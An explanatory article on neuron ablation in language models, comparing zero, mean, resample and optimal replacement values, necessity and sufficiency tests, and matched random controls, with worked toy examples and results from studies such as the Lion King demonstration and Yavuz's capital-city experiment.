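# Ablating sets of neurons to test whether a language model needs them

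## What is done when neurons are ablated, and what is it meant to show?

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher replaces the output of chosen parts, usually with zero, while the network runs, and checks whether its behaviour changes. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, the chosen parts are often neurons, which are numerical units. Even a mid-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. If ablating a few dozen neurons stops the model from doing something it could do before, researchers commonly conclude that those neurons were "causally necessary" for it. They have drawn this conclusion, for instance, about neurons linked to particular languages and neurons linked to invented answers.

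In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job that a person can identify. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a demonstration from that essay. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The answer takes two steps, first to the hero, Simba, and then to his father's killer, Scar. The intact model answered "Scar". Goodfire had found a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons in an attribution graph, a map of the internal units that contribute to an output. When Goodfire removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability it gave to "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability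 stayed at 0.91.

The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that losing any 18 neurons would have spoiled the answer. The wrong answer, "Simba", is also suggestive, because a model would give it if it completed the first step but missed the second. But small models tend to make the same kind of mistake with no neurons removed. Yavuz gave 20 two-step questions to three models with one to two billion parameters. The models could answer nearly every step when asked separately, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions, and they typically erred by giving the intermediate answer. So the ablation may only have made the model more likely to make this common mistake. Yavuz also notes that Goodfire's public write-up does not report how the neurons were removed or why there were 18 of them.

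The reasoning behind ablation experiments is much older than language models. In 1861 the physician Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage he found in the left frontal lobe at autopsy, and neuroscientists have since inferred what brain regions do from what people and animals cannot do without them. This method is far easier to apply to a neural network than to a brain, because the experimenter can silence a single unit exactly, run the same input again, and then restore the unit.

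Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers, and their results show why it is useful to ablate a neuron rather than only look at what activates it. They measured each unit's selectivity with an index from neuroscience: take the unit's average activity on the class of image that activates it most, subtract its average activity on all the other classes, and divide by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 9 on pictures of the digit 7 and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Then they set units to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the drop (a rank correlation of 0.095), and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the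 correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Even if a neuron responds only to sevens and looks like the network's detector for them, the network may perform well without it.

### What a neuron is, and what zeroing takes away

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to that list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream as a running sum:

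stream after layer i = stream after layer i−1 + attention outputᵢ + MLP outputᵢ

The attention block brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. The MLP block expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, called the hidden layer, then projects that list back down to the stream's length. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, and its activation is its value at one token position. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues the effects of the model's individual neurons.

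In most current models two weighted sums of the stream determine the activation. The first, the gate, passes through a function called SiLU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The model multiplies the result by the second sum. For neuron j, with gate weights gⱼ, "up" weights uⱼ and a normalised copy x of the stream,

aⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ · x) × (uⱼ · x)

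Since the second factor can be negative, so can the activation.

The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, wⱼ, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). This vector is the neuron's column in the matrix that projects the hidden layer back down. The input changes how much of wⱼ is added and with which sign, but not wⱼ itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so with negative activations, so what it adds points opposite to its fixed vector.

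The output of the MLP block is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all its neurons, so setting aⱼ to zero removes only neuron j's term. In a toy model, the stream has two coordinates, the MLP block has three neurons, and the stream entering the block is (1, 1).

| Neuron | Activation aⱼ | Output vector wⱼ | Contribution aⱼwⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, −0.5) | (3, −1.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | −1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

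The neurons' contributions add up to (2, −0.5), so the stream leaves the block as (3, 0.5). With neuron 1 set to zero, the contributions add up to (−1, 1), and the stream leaves as (0, 2). The difference between the two outputs, (3, −1.5), is exactly neuron 1's contribution.

Suppose this is the last layer, and the two coordinates are the model's scores, called logits, for "Scar" and "Simba" as the next token. The model turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum. The ablation lowers the probability of "Scar" from 0.92 to 0.12.

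The removal is exact only at the point where it happens. In a real model, more layers usually follow, and their outputs change because they take the altered stream as input. The effect on the answer can therefore be larger or smaller than the missing vector alone would suggest.

An experimenter also has to decide where in the text to intervene. Zeroing a neuron at every position is equivalent to deleting its column from the projection matrix. Yavuz's experiments overwrite activations only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. This test would miss a neuron that contributed only earlier, for example while the model was processing the film's title.

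Neuron counts are hard to compare across studies because "neuron" has more than one meaning. Some studies call any output row of any weight matrix a neuron, including rows of attention matrices. Under that definition, the gate row and the up row of a single hidden unit count as two neurons. A row of the down projection also counts as one, but zeroing it blocks one coordinate of what the MLP block adds to the residual stream and leaves every hidden unit running. Morcos and colleagues treat a whole feature map of an image network as one unit. The definition can greatly change the count. When Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind one grammatical behaviour, they needed about 100 times fewer if they counted coordinates of the hidden layer than if they counted coordinates of the MLP block's output. A behaviour attributed to 50 neurons in one paper may therefore be no more concentrated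 than one attributed to 5,000 in another.

### How to measure the damage

To say that a behaviour failed, a study needs a number that falls when the behaviour does. The most direct one is the probability of the right token, usually on a logarithmic scale. The log-probability of token xₜ, given the tokens before it, is

ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

and its unit is the nat. It is zero for a certainty and increasingly negative for unlikelier tokens. In the Lion King demonstration the log-probability of "Scar" was −0.09 with the random neurons gone and −1.43 with the selected ones gone, a difference of about 1.3 nats.

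Many studies compare two candidate answers instead. Yavuz uses the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, and divides the loss of margin by the intact model's margin. A result of 1 means that the two answers are level, and anything above 1 means that the wrong one is ahead. In the toy model, the margin goes from 2.5 to −2, a loss of 4.5, or 1.8 times the original. The same loss would not have flipped the answer if the margin had started at 6, so whether an answer flips depends partly on the original margin.

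For running text, the standard summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the N tokens of the text. If a model gives the three tokens of a tiny text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average negative log-probability is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The average inside the exponential is the loss, the quantity that training drives down. A small percentage rise in loss is a somewhat larger one in perplexity: if the loss goes up by 2.9 percent, from 2.00 to 2.058, perplexity goes from 7.4 to 7.8.

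These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which inputs they come from. Target prompts call for the behaviour that the neurons are supposed to support, and control prompts do not. For a claim about neurons that link the steps of a question, two-step questions are targets, and one-step questions about the same facts could serve as controls. If the ablated model fails on both, it may have lost the facts, or the ability to answer questions at all. The 18 random neurons in the Lion King demonstration are a different kind of control. Ablating them shows that the choice of neurons mattered for this riddle, but not how the model would have done on another one.

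### What the claim of necessity says

The claim that a model needs a set of neurons S is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if S were inactive. Researchers often write it in the do() notation from the study of causation: under do(S = 0), behaviour B fails on inputs D, as judged by measure M. Here "do" means that the experimenter forces the activations to zero. Observing that the model does badly whenever these neurons happen to be inactive would be much weaker evidence, since an unfamiliar prompt could cause both.

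Whether an ablation shows that a set of neurons is necessary depends partly on what is measured, as Yavuz's results illustrate. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut its margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random ones changed almost nothing. The selected neurons were therefore necessary for a margin of the usual size but not for the right answer, because a model that keeps 73 percent of its margin still picks the right option. Yavuz had first set the threshold at half the margin, but none of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons reached it. Yavuz openly reports then switching to thresholds relative to the effect of the whole group.

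The same paper shows how much an ablation result can depend on how the behaviour is described. For each of 11 two-step questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and zeroed them. The model still answered three of the questions correctly. Asked for the birth country of the Mona Lisa's painter, the ablated model said "France", which is neither the right answer nor the intermediate step, Leonardo. Asked in which country the Beatles' home city lies, it said "Liverpool, England". That answer fails if the behaviour is defined as beginning with the right answer, but passes if the right answer can appear anywhere. A reader who learns only that the neurons were necessary for two-step reasoning cannot know which definition a study used.

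An ablation tested on one riddle supports a claim only about that riddle. A claim about riddles in general requires testing more of them, preferably ones that weren't used to choose the neurons. The replacement value matters as much as the choice of inputs. In the capital-city experiment, overwriting the same 12 neurons with their activations from other questions had almost no effect.

In the Lion King result, whether the behaviour failed depends on the measure. Without the 18 neurons, "Scar" was no longer the most probable answer to the one riddle, so the behaviour failed by that measure. If failure instead meant a probability below 0.1, the same run would not have counted as a failure, because "Scar" still had a probability of 0.24, which is substantial for one name in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

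### Necessary, sufficient, and necessary one by one

A set of neurons is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives with only that set left intact. A set is also called sufficient if the behaviour appears when an experimenter writes the right activations into it. A necessary set may not be sufficient in either sense, because the behaviour may need other neurons too.

Arora and colleagues measure both properties on the same scale. Their task is subject–verb agreement: after "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the difference between the two logits. They choose a set of neurons, which they call a circuit, and score the model when it is intact, when only the circuit is intact, when only the circuit is ablated, and when everything is ablated. Then

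faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient and should be near 1. Completeness measures whether it is necessary and, despite its name, should be near 0, because a model without the circuit should do no better than a fully ablated one. If the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5, a circuit that scores 3.65 alone has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model scores 0.85 without the circuit, completeness is 0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, a set of about 200 neurons came close to both ideal scores. Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40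 others. These results are stronger evidence than an ablation alone would give, but they cover a narrow piece of grammar, and the ablated neurons were set to their average activations rather than to zero.

Whether a set of neurons is sufficient also depends on what else stays on. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLP blocks into many small ones and picks a few of them for each token. The pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that on each token the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts stayed on, along with a shared expert that is always active. The surviving 8 percent,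 which changed from token to token, were enough for nearly normal prediction when the shared expert and all of the attention blocks also stayed on. In 23 other runs of the test, on open models of many sizes, inneratom-ai often had to keep a much larger share of neurons on to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, that share was 37.9 percent in the smallest model and 21.5 percent in the largest.

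An experiment showing that "these 18 neurons are necessary" shows that the model fails when all 18 are ablated together, but the model may still succeed when only one of them is ablated. For example, say the right answer leads by a margin of 3, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that margin. Zeroing either neuron leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly. Zeroing both leaves a margin of −1, so the model gets the answer wrong. The two neurons are therefore necessary as a pair, though neither is necessary individually. Adding 16 neurons that have no effect on the margin would produce a set of 18 that still counts as necessary.

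Changing a single neuron can sometimes change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of one late neuron by factors from 0 (zero ablation) to 2. In most of the questions, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital. For recalled facts, such a large effect from one neuron seems to be the exception. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz tested every subset of the 12-neuron groups and found that changing the model's answer rarely required overwriting the whole group.

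## What should replace the activation: zero or another value?

Many ablation studies replace a neuron's activation with zero. But the neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, and then zeroing takes away two things at once. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, separates them by treating a component's output as an average plus a deviation. For a neuron's activation on input x,

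a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A neuron's activation on an input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the neuron's average activation over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the difference from that average on x. Zeroing the activation removes both terms, while mean ablation replaces the activation with μ and so removes only δ(x). Only δ(x) holds information about which input in the set the model has received, because μ is the same for all of them.

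Suppose a model's margin for the right answer is 3 + 0.8a, where a is the activation of one neuron. Over four questions, a steady neuron takes the values 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6, while a variable neuron takes 0, 0, 5 and 5. Both average 2.5. The table gives the margin on the fourth question with each neuron. The last row is resample ablation, which replaces the activation with its value on another input.

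| What the experimenter writes | Margin with the steady neuron | Margin with the variable neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 5.08 | 7 |
| Zero | 3 | 3 |
| The mean, 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| The value from another question | 4.92 or 5 | 3 or 7 |

Zeroing the steady neuron removes 41 percent of the margin, so a study with a threshold of a quarter of the margin would count the neuron as necessary. But its activation is nearly the same on every question, so it can't help the model distinguish them, and its mean or a value from another question works almost as well as the original. The variable neuron does distinguish between questions. Replacing its activation with the mean lowers the margin from 7 points to 5, and using a value from another question lowers it to 3.

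### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities found a group of steady neurons. After three worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B had to answer ten questions by giving the letter of one of two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured how zeroing each neuron in layers 14 and 21 affected the margin and took the six neurons with the largest effects. Yavuz chose six more using a quick estimate of the same effect, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the margin changes with that activation.

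These are the 12 neurons whose zeroing cut the margin by 27 percent, and they also passed checks other than the comparison with random neurons. Their individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and no pair's joint effect differed noticeably from the sum of its two separate effects. When Yavuz reworded the questions, the subsets of the group kept nearly the same order of importance, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the group cut the margin by 24 percent.

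The same neuron, number 692 in layer 14, had the largest effect on all ten questions, and it still did after Yavuz swapped options A and B. This might have raised suspicion, because a neuron that held information about Paris would be unlikely to have the largest effect for every other capital as well.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The margin didn't change when the other question had the same correct letter, and it rose by 1 percent when the other question had the opposite letter. The opposite-letter test was needed because the neurons could have encoded the letter to print rather than the city. If they had, activations from a "B" question should have hurt the model on an "A" question. Replacing the activations with their average over other capital questions also had no effect.

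This is because the neurons' activations were large but varied little between questions. Their median size was 2.53, while the median deviation from a neuron's own average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed a typical neuron's activation by about twenty times its normal variation. The selection method probably made such neurons likely to turn up, because zeroing has a large effect on any neuron whose activation is large and whose output the margin depends on, even if the activation never varies.

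The 12 neurons may still carry some information. Every replacement value came from a capital question in the same two-option format, so whatever those questions have in common stayed in place. The neurons could, for example, help the model recognise that it should answer with a letter. Using replacement values from unrelated text could test this. The experiment also covers only one small model, and other groups of neurons behave differently. On two-step questions, Yavuz found groups for which values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros.

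### The replacement that does the least damage

The replacement value can itself make the model worse. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which overwriting a component does harm. One is deletion, where the model loses the information about the input that the component used to supply. The other is spoofing, where the new value supplies false information. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components supply and produce a combination that never came up in training. In the toy example, changing the variable neuron from 5 to 0 is partly spoofing, because 0 is that neuron's activation on two of the other questions.

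A researcher who wants to know what the component contributed is interested in deletion. To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model least:

a* = arg minₐ E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, and M(x; a) is its output when the component is fixed at the value a. The loss L measures how far apart the two outputs are. E averages this loss over inputs from the task, and "arg min" gives the value of a that makes the average smallest.

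The methods differ in how much preparation they need:

- For zero ablation, the experimenter needs only the list of neurons.
- For mean ablation, the experimenter chooses a reference set, runs the intact model on it, averages each neuron's activations, and writes those averages in during the test.
- For resample ablation, the experimenter runs the intact model on another input and copies the activations from that run.
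- For optimal ablation, no formula gives a* directly. Li and Janson usually start from the mean and adjust the constant step by step by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. Li and Janson prove that random replacement values can't do better, as long as they don't depend on the input. The average loss from random values is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Neither zero nor the optimal constant gives the model any information about the input, so if zeroing does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing.

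The toy model shows how the two parts of an activation enter into this. Let the damage be the squared change in the margin. Averaged over the four questions, the damage from writing in a constant c is

0.64 × [ variance of a + (μ − c)² ]

The best constant is then the mean, which leaves only the damage from the neuron's variance. For the steady neuron, the average damage is 0.003 with the mean and 4.003 with zero, so almost all of the damage from zeroing comes from the distance between 2.5 and 0. For the variable neuron, the average damage is 4 with the mean and 8 with zero. In a real model, the later layers don't respond linearly, so the best constant may differ from the mean.

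Li and Janson compared the methods in the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss from zeroing, 33.0 percent of the loss from mean ablation, and 17.7 percent of the loss from resampling. By their account, most of the damage from ablating these components with the common methods is therefore spoofing. These percentages may not apply to single neurons, which are much smaller than heads or MLP blocks. The optimal constant would presumably do no harm in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, since the mean did none.

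### Does zero put the model in a state it has never been in?

Later layers learn during training to work with the outputs that earlier layers normally produce. If a neuron's output is always near 2.5 and ablation sets it to 0, later layers get inputs unlike any they received in training (called off-distribution), and they may fail for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's role. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", so it repeats its main zero-ablation tests using mean activations instead.

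The choice of replacement value can affect how much of a model can be removed. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to shrink GPT-2 Small to the parts it needs for one task, such as predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Zeroing a component is equivalent to cutting it out, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias, a fixed vector that the model adds on every input. By zeroing components, they could make the model about 20 percent smaller before its accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they made it 33 percent smaller and it still got every test item right. They think zeroing is more likely to give later components inputs outside their usual distribution.

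A simpler possibility is that the model needs the constant itself. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few extremely large values in the residual stream of language models. Setting them to zero made perplexity rise enormously, but setting them to their means did no harm, so they seem to work as fixed biases. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the test on more models and questioned whether removing such values is always harmful. A model that breaks without a bias was using it, even if the bias doesn't depend on the input. Comparing zero with the mean shows that the constant part matters, but not whether the model needed it or was merely disrupted by its absence.

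These examples concern whole components or values in the residual stream. Setting individual MLP neurons to zero is often less of a concern. A strongly negative input brings the gate close to zero, so many of these neurons stay near zero unless something in the text activates them, and zero is an ordinary value for them. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of a large model's neuron activations raised its loss only slightly.

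*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their mean. For each of many grammatical phenomena, the study selected the 1 percent of a model's units most closely linked to it, ablated them both ways, and measured the drop in performance on sentences not used for the selection. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, the drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541), where the means often differed clearly from zero.

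But the neurons in a target set aren't typical neurons. Researchers choose them because they seem to matter, and often because zeroing them does damage. The median size of 2.53 in Yavuz's group is one example of where this can lead. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, also conclude that units specialised for a task rarely rest at zero. They looked for neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their prompts came in pairs, a true statement and a false one that differed in a single detail. For any replacement value v, they define a "dose":

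λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where the neuron pushes the model toward neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the other prompt.

Say a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that m is 2.5. On the true statement, Δ is −1 and zeroing is a dose of −5, which puts the activation five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. On the false statement, Δ is +1 and zeroing is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Zeroing this neuron could therefore make the model worse at recognising true statements and better at recognising false ones, even though the neuron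 contributes to both verdicts. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the model's response was roughly linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off further out.

The other replacements have problems on this scale too. If the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average. The dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, because the formula divides by Δ, and when the two activations are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint becomes a large dose. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues saw had an absolute value of 5.1. Resampling from such a set is about equally likely to draw a value from a statement of the same kind, which changes almost nothing, or from one of the opposite kind, which reverses the signal. A single resampled run may therefore make a neuron look irrelevant when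 another draw would have flipped the answer.

A neuron's mean can also be a value it never takes, such as 2.5 for the variable neuron in the toy example. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both means and zeros can push a model off-distribution, and prefers activations from matched counterfactual inputs. It tested all three on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ablating the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to each domain of tasks. With every replacement and in every domain, accuracy fell more when the ablated neurons belonged to the tested domain than when they belonged to another. The choice of value can change the size of an effect without changing such a comparison. Means are also not always gentler than zeros, since a few "keystone" neurons make a model collapse even when researchers overwrite them with their means.

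### The case for zero

Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that setting them to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their means. They used zero in the rest of their experiments. Their networks applied ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Mean ablation probably did more harm because a unit that outputs zero on most images still has a mean above zero, so mean ablation makes it slightly active on images where it should be inactive. The same happens to the variable neuron in the toy example on the first question, where its activation is 0. Setting it to zero changes nothing, while setting it to its mean raises the margin by 2.

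Morcos and colleagues also warned that clamping a unit to a value it rarely takes would probably damage performance drastically. That would account for the opposite results in GPT-2 Small and the image networks if the better replacement is the value closer to the unit's usual activation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) turned this idea into a method called peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They worked with neurons inside attention heads, most of which have activations centred on zero, and ablated randomly chosen halves of them. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting tokens fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 percent with peak values, 49.7 percent with means and 48.0 percent with zeros.

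Resampling was far worse in that model, with 17.9 to 27.0 percent correct. Its replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, whereas Yavuz took them from questions of the same kind and saw no damage. Yavuz also changed only 12 neurons, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, "resample ablation" can be mild or harsh depending on where the values come from, so studies that use it need to report the source of the values.

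*Thinking Sparks!* gives different reasons for zeroing. Its open-ended mathematics problems vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that there is no obvious reference set to average over. In a pilot, mean-ablating five attention heads associated with reasoning lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit, so the method didn't distinguish between the groups. The study therefore tests what happens when a group of heads is "completely turned off", for which zero is the natural choice. It treats a large drop in score as evidence that the model needs the heads in that sense only, and doesn't claim to measure how they normally work.

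That is a reasonable defence of the question, but the pilot only weakly supports the method. Mean ablation may have failed to separate the groups because the reference set was poor, or because the input-dependent parts of the two groups were about equally important. A method also isn't better just because it finds a difference. In the capital-city experiment, zeroing separated the selected neurons from random ones very clearly, although the selected neurons showed no sign of holding information about the question.

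*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studies neurons in reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. It uses zero because mean ablation gave results that varied more from one model to the next. But consistency alone doesn't show that zero is the better choice, since a method can give consistent results because it removes the same large constant every time.

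### Which question each value answers

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice of replacement partly determines which task a researcher is studying. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so that they could check the right answer. At each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. This calculation needs each character's position, which one connection in the network supplies. Because the positions are the same for every input, resampling copies in the information that was already there, and the connection appears unnecessary. It appears necessary when the researchers use zeroing instead, because that destroys the position information.

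Both results are valid, because whether the connection belongs in the explanation depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of the task or takes it for granted. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the sentence about Mary and John. Zeroing can reveal the parts that make GPT-2 produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves those parts working and tests only how the model picks the right name.

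| Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the model still show the behaviour if it loses everything the neurons add, including any constant part? |
| Mean over similar prompts | Does the behaviour depend on how the neurons respond to this prompt in particular? |
| Value from another prompt | Does the behaviour change if the neurons respond as they would to that other prompt? |
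| Optimal constant | How well could the model do if the neurons told it nothing about the input? |

For the two middle rows, the answer also depends on which other prompts the researcher uses. One example is the 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B, which Goodfire removed by a method its write-up doesn't specify. If these neurons are active mainly on text about the film, as their label suggests, their average over general text is close to zero, and mean ablation would do nearly the same as zeroing. Their average over other questions about *The Lion King* would be much higher. Replacing their activations with that average would preserve the signal that the text is about the film and remove only what is specific to the riddle. If the model then still answered "Scar", it would need these neurons to recognise the film, but not to get from Simba to his father's killer.

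## Would other neurons have done the same damage?

Ablating neurons usually harms a model's performance, whatever value replaces their activations, because the later layers were trained to work with all of them. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) switched off 126 randomly chosen neurons in Qwen3-8B, about 0.01 percent of the total. (They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron.) The model's score on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 94.2 to 63.8 percent, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 82 percent. If a researcher had labelled those 126 neurons "mathematics neurons" beforehand, the ablation would have seemed to confirm the label.

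The damage from ablating a target set means little until a researcher compares it with the damage from ablating other neurons. The usual comparison is a matched random set, drawn from the non-target neurons so that it has as many neurons in each layer as the target set. The researcher ablates this set in the same way, on the same prompts and at the same token positions, then repeats the procedure with new random sets.

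### What to match

Researchers can match a random set to the target set on more than the number of neurons and their layers, and each additional match rules out another explanation of the damage.

| Property matched | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|
| Number | Losing that many neurons does this much harm, whichever they are |
| Layer | Neurons in those layers matter more than others |
| Module (type of weight matrix) | That type of matrix is more fragile than others |
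| Size of weights | Neurons with large weights do more harm when removed |
| Size of activations, or of the vector removed | Any equally large change to the residual stream would do the same |

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows how much the damage can depend on which layers are ablated. The study removed six random layers at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity reached 204,370 in the trial that included the first layer and averaged 350 in the other trials. Whole layers are much larger than sets of neurons, but ablating a target set concentrated in the first layer could likewise do more damage than ablating neurons drawn from any layer, simply because of where the target neurons are.

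If the control set must match the target set's size in each layer, some layers may not have enough other components to choose from. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of attention heads in a reasoning model, the largest target set included most of the heads in some late layers. If it included 60 percent of a layer's heads, only 40 percent remained for the control, which therefore had to include some of the target heads. This is rarely a problem with neurons, since a layer has thousands of them.

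In studies that count rows of attention matrices as neurons, the damage from ablating random neurons can depend on which matrix they come from. When Ji and colleagues ablated random neurons from only one type of matrix in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Math500 score fell from 74.8 to 62.8 percent for the attention keys but rose slightly, to 76.4 percent, for the MLP's up projection.

Weight size made a larger difference. In the same model, removing random neurons left a Math500 score of 68.8 percent, while removing the same number of neurons with large weights left 10.8 percent. A selection method that merely favoured large weights could therefore lower the score by 58 points more than random selection, without having found anything about mathematics. Removing the neurons that Ji and colleagues studied, which they call keystone neurons, did more damage than removing neurons with large weights,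 bringing every score to zero.

Zeroing a neuron whose activation is already near zero changes almost nothing. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of a model's activations with little harm. If Qwen3-32B is similar, only one or two of the 18 random neurons in the Lion King demonstration would have been strongly active on a given token. Zeroing the random set may have left the answer intact partly because most of its neurons were barely active.

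In the toy model from the first section, neuron 1 adds the vector (3, −1.5), of length 3.35, to the stream, while neurons 2 and 3 each add a vector of length 1. Zeroing neuron 1 therefore changes the stream over three times as much as zeroing either of the others, even though each ablation removes one neuron. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, examines how much of an ablation's effect would follow from any change of the same size at the same place.

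*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches this size for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active units. It measures the length of the vector that the target features add to the residual stream, then adds random features to a control set one by one until their combined vector is about as long. The same could be done with neurons by summing their contributions aⱼwⱼ. The control set may then contain more units than the target set. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) keeps the number of units matched by pairing each feature with five random features of similar magnitude at the same token positions. The tested features still did more damage than their controls.

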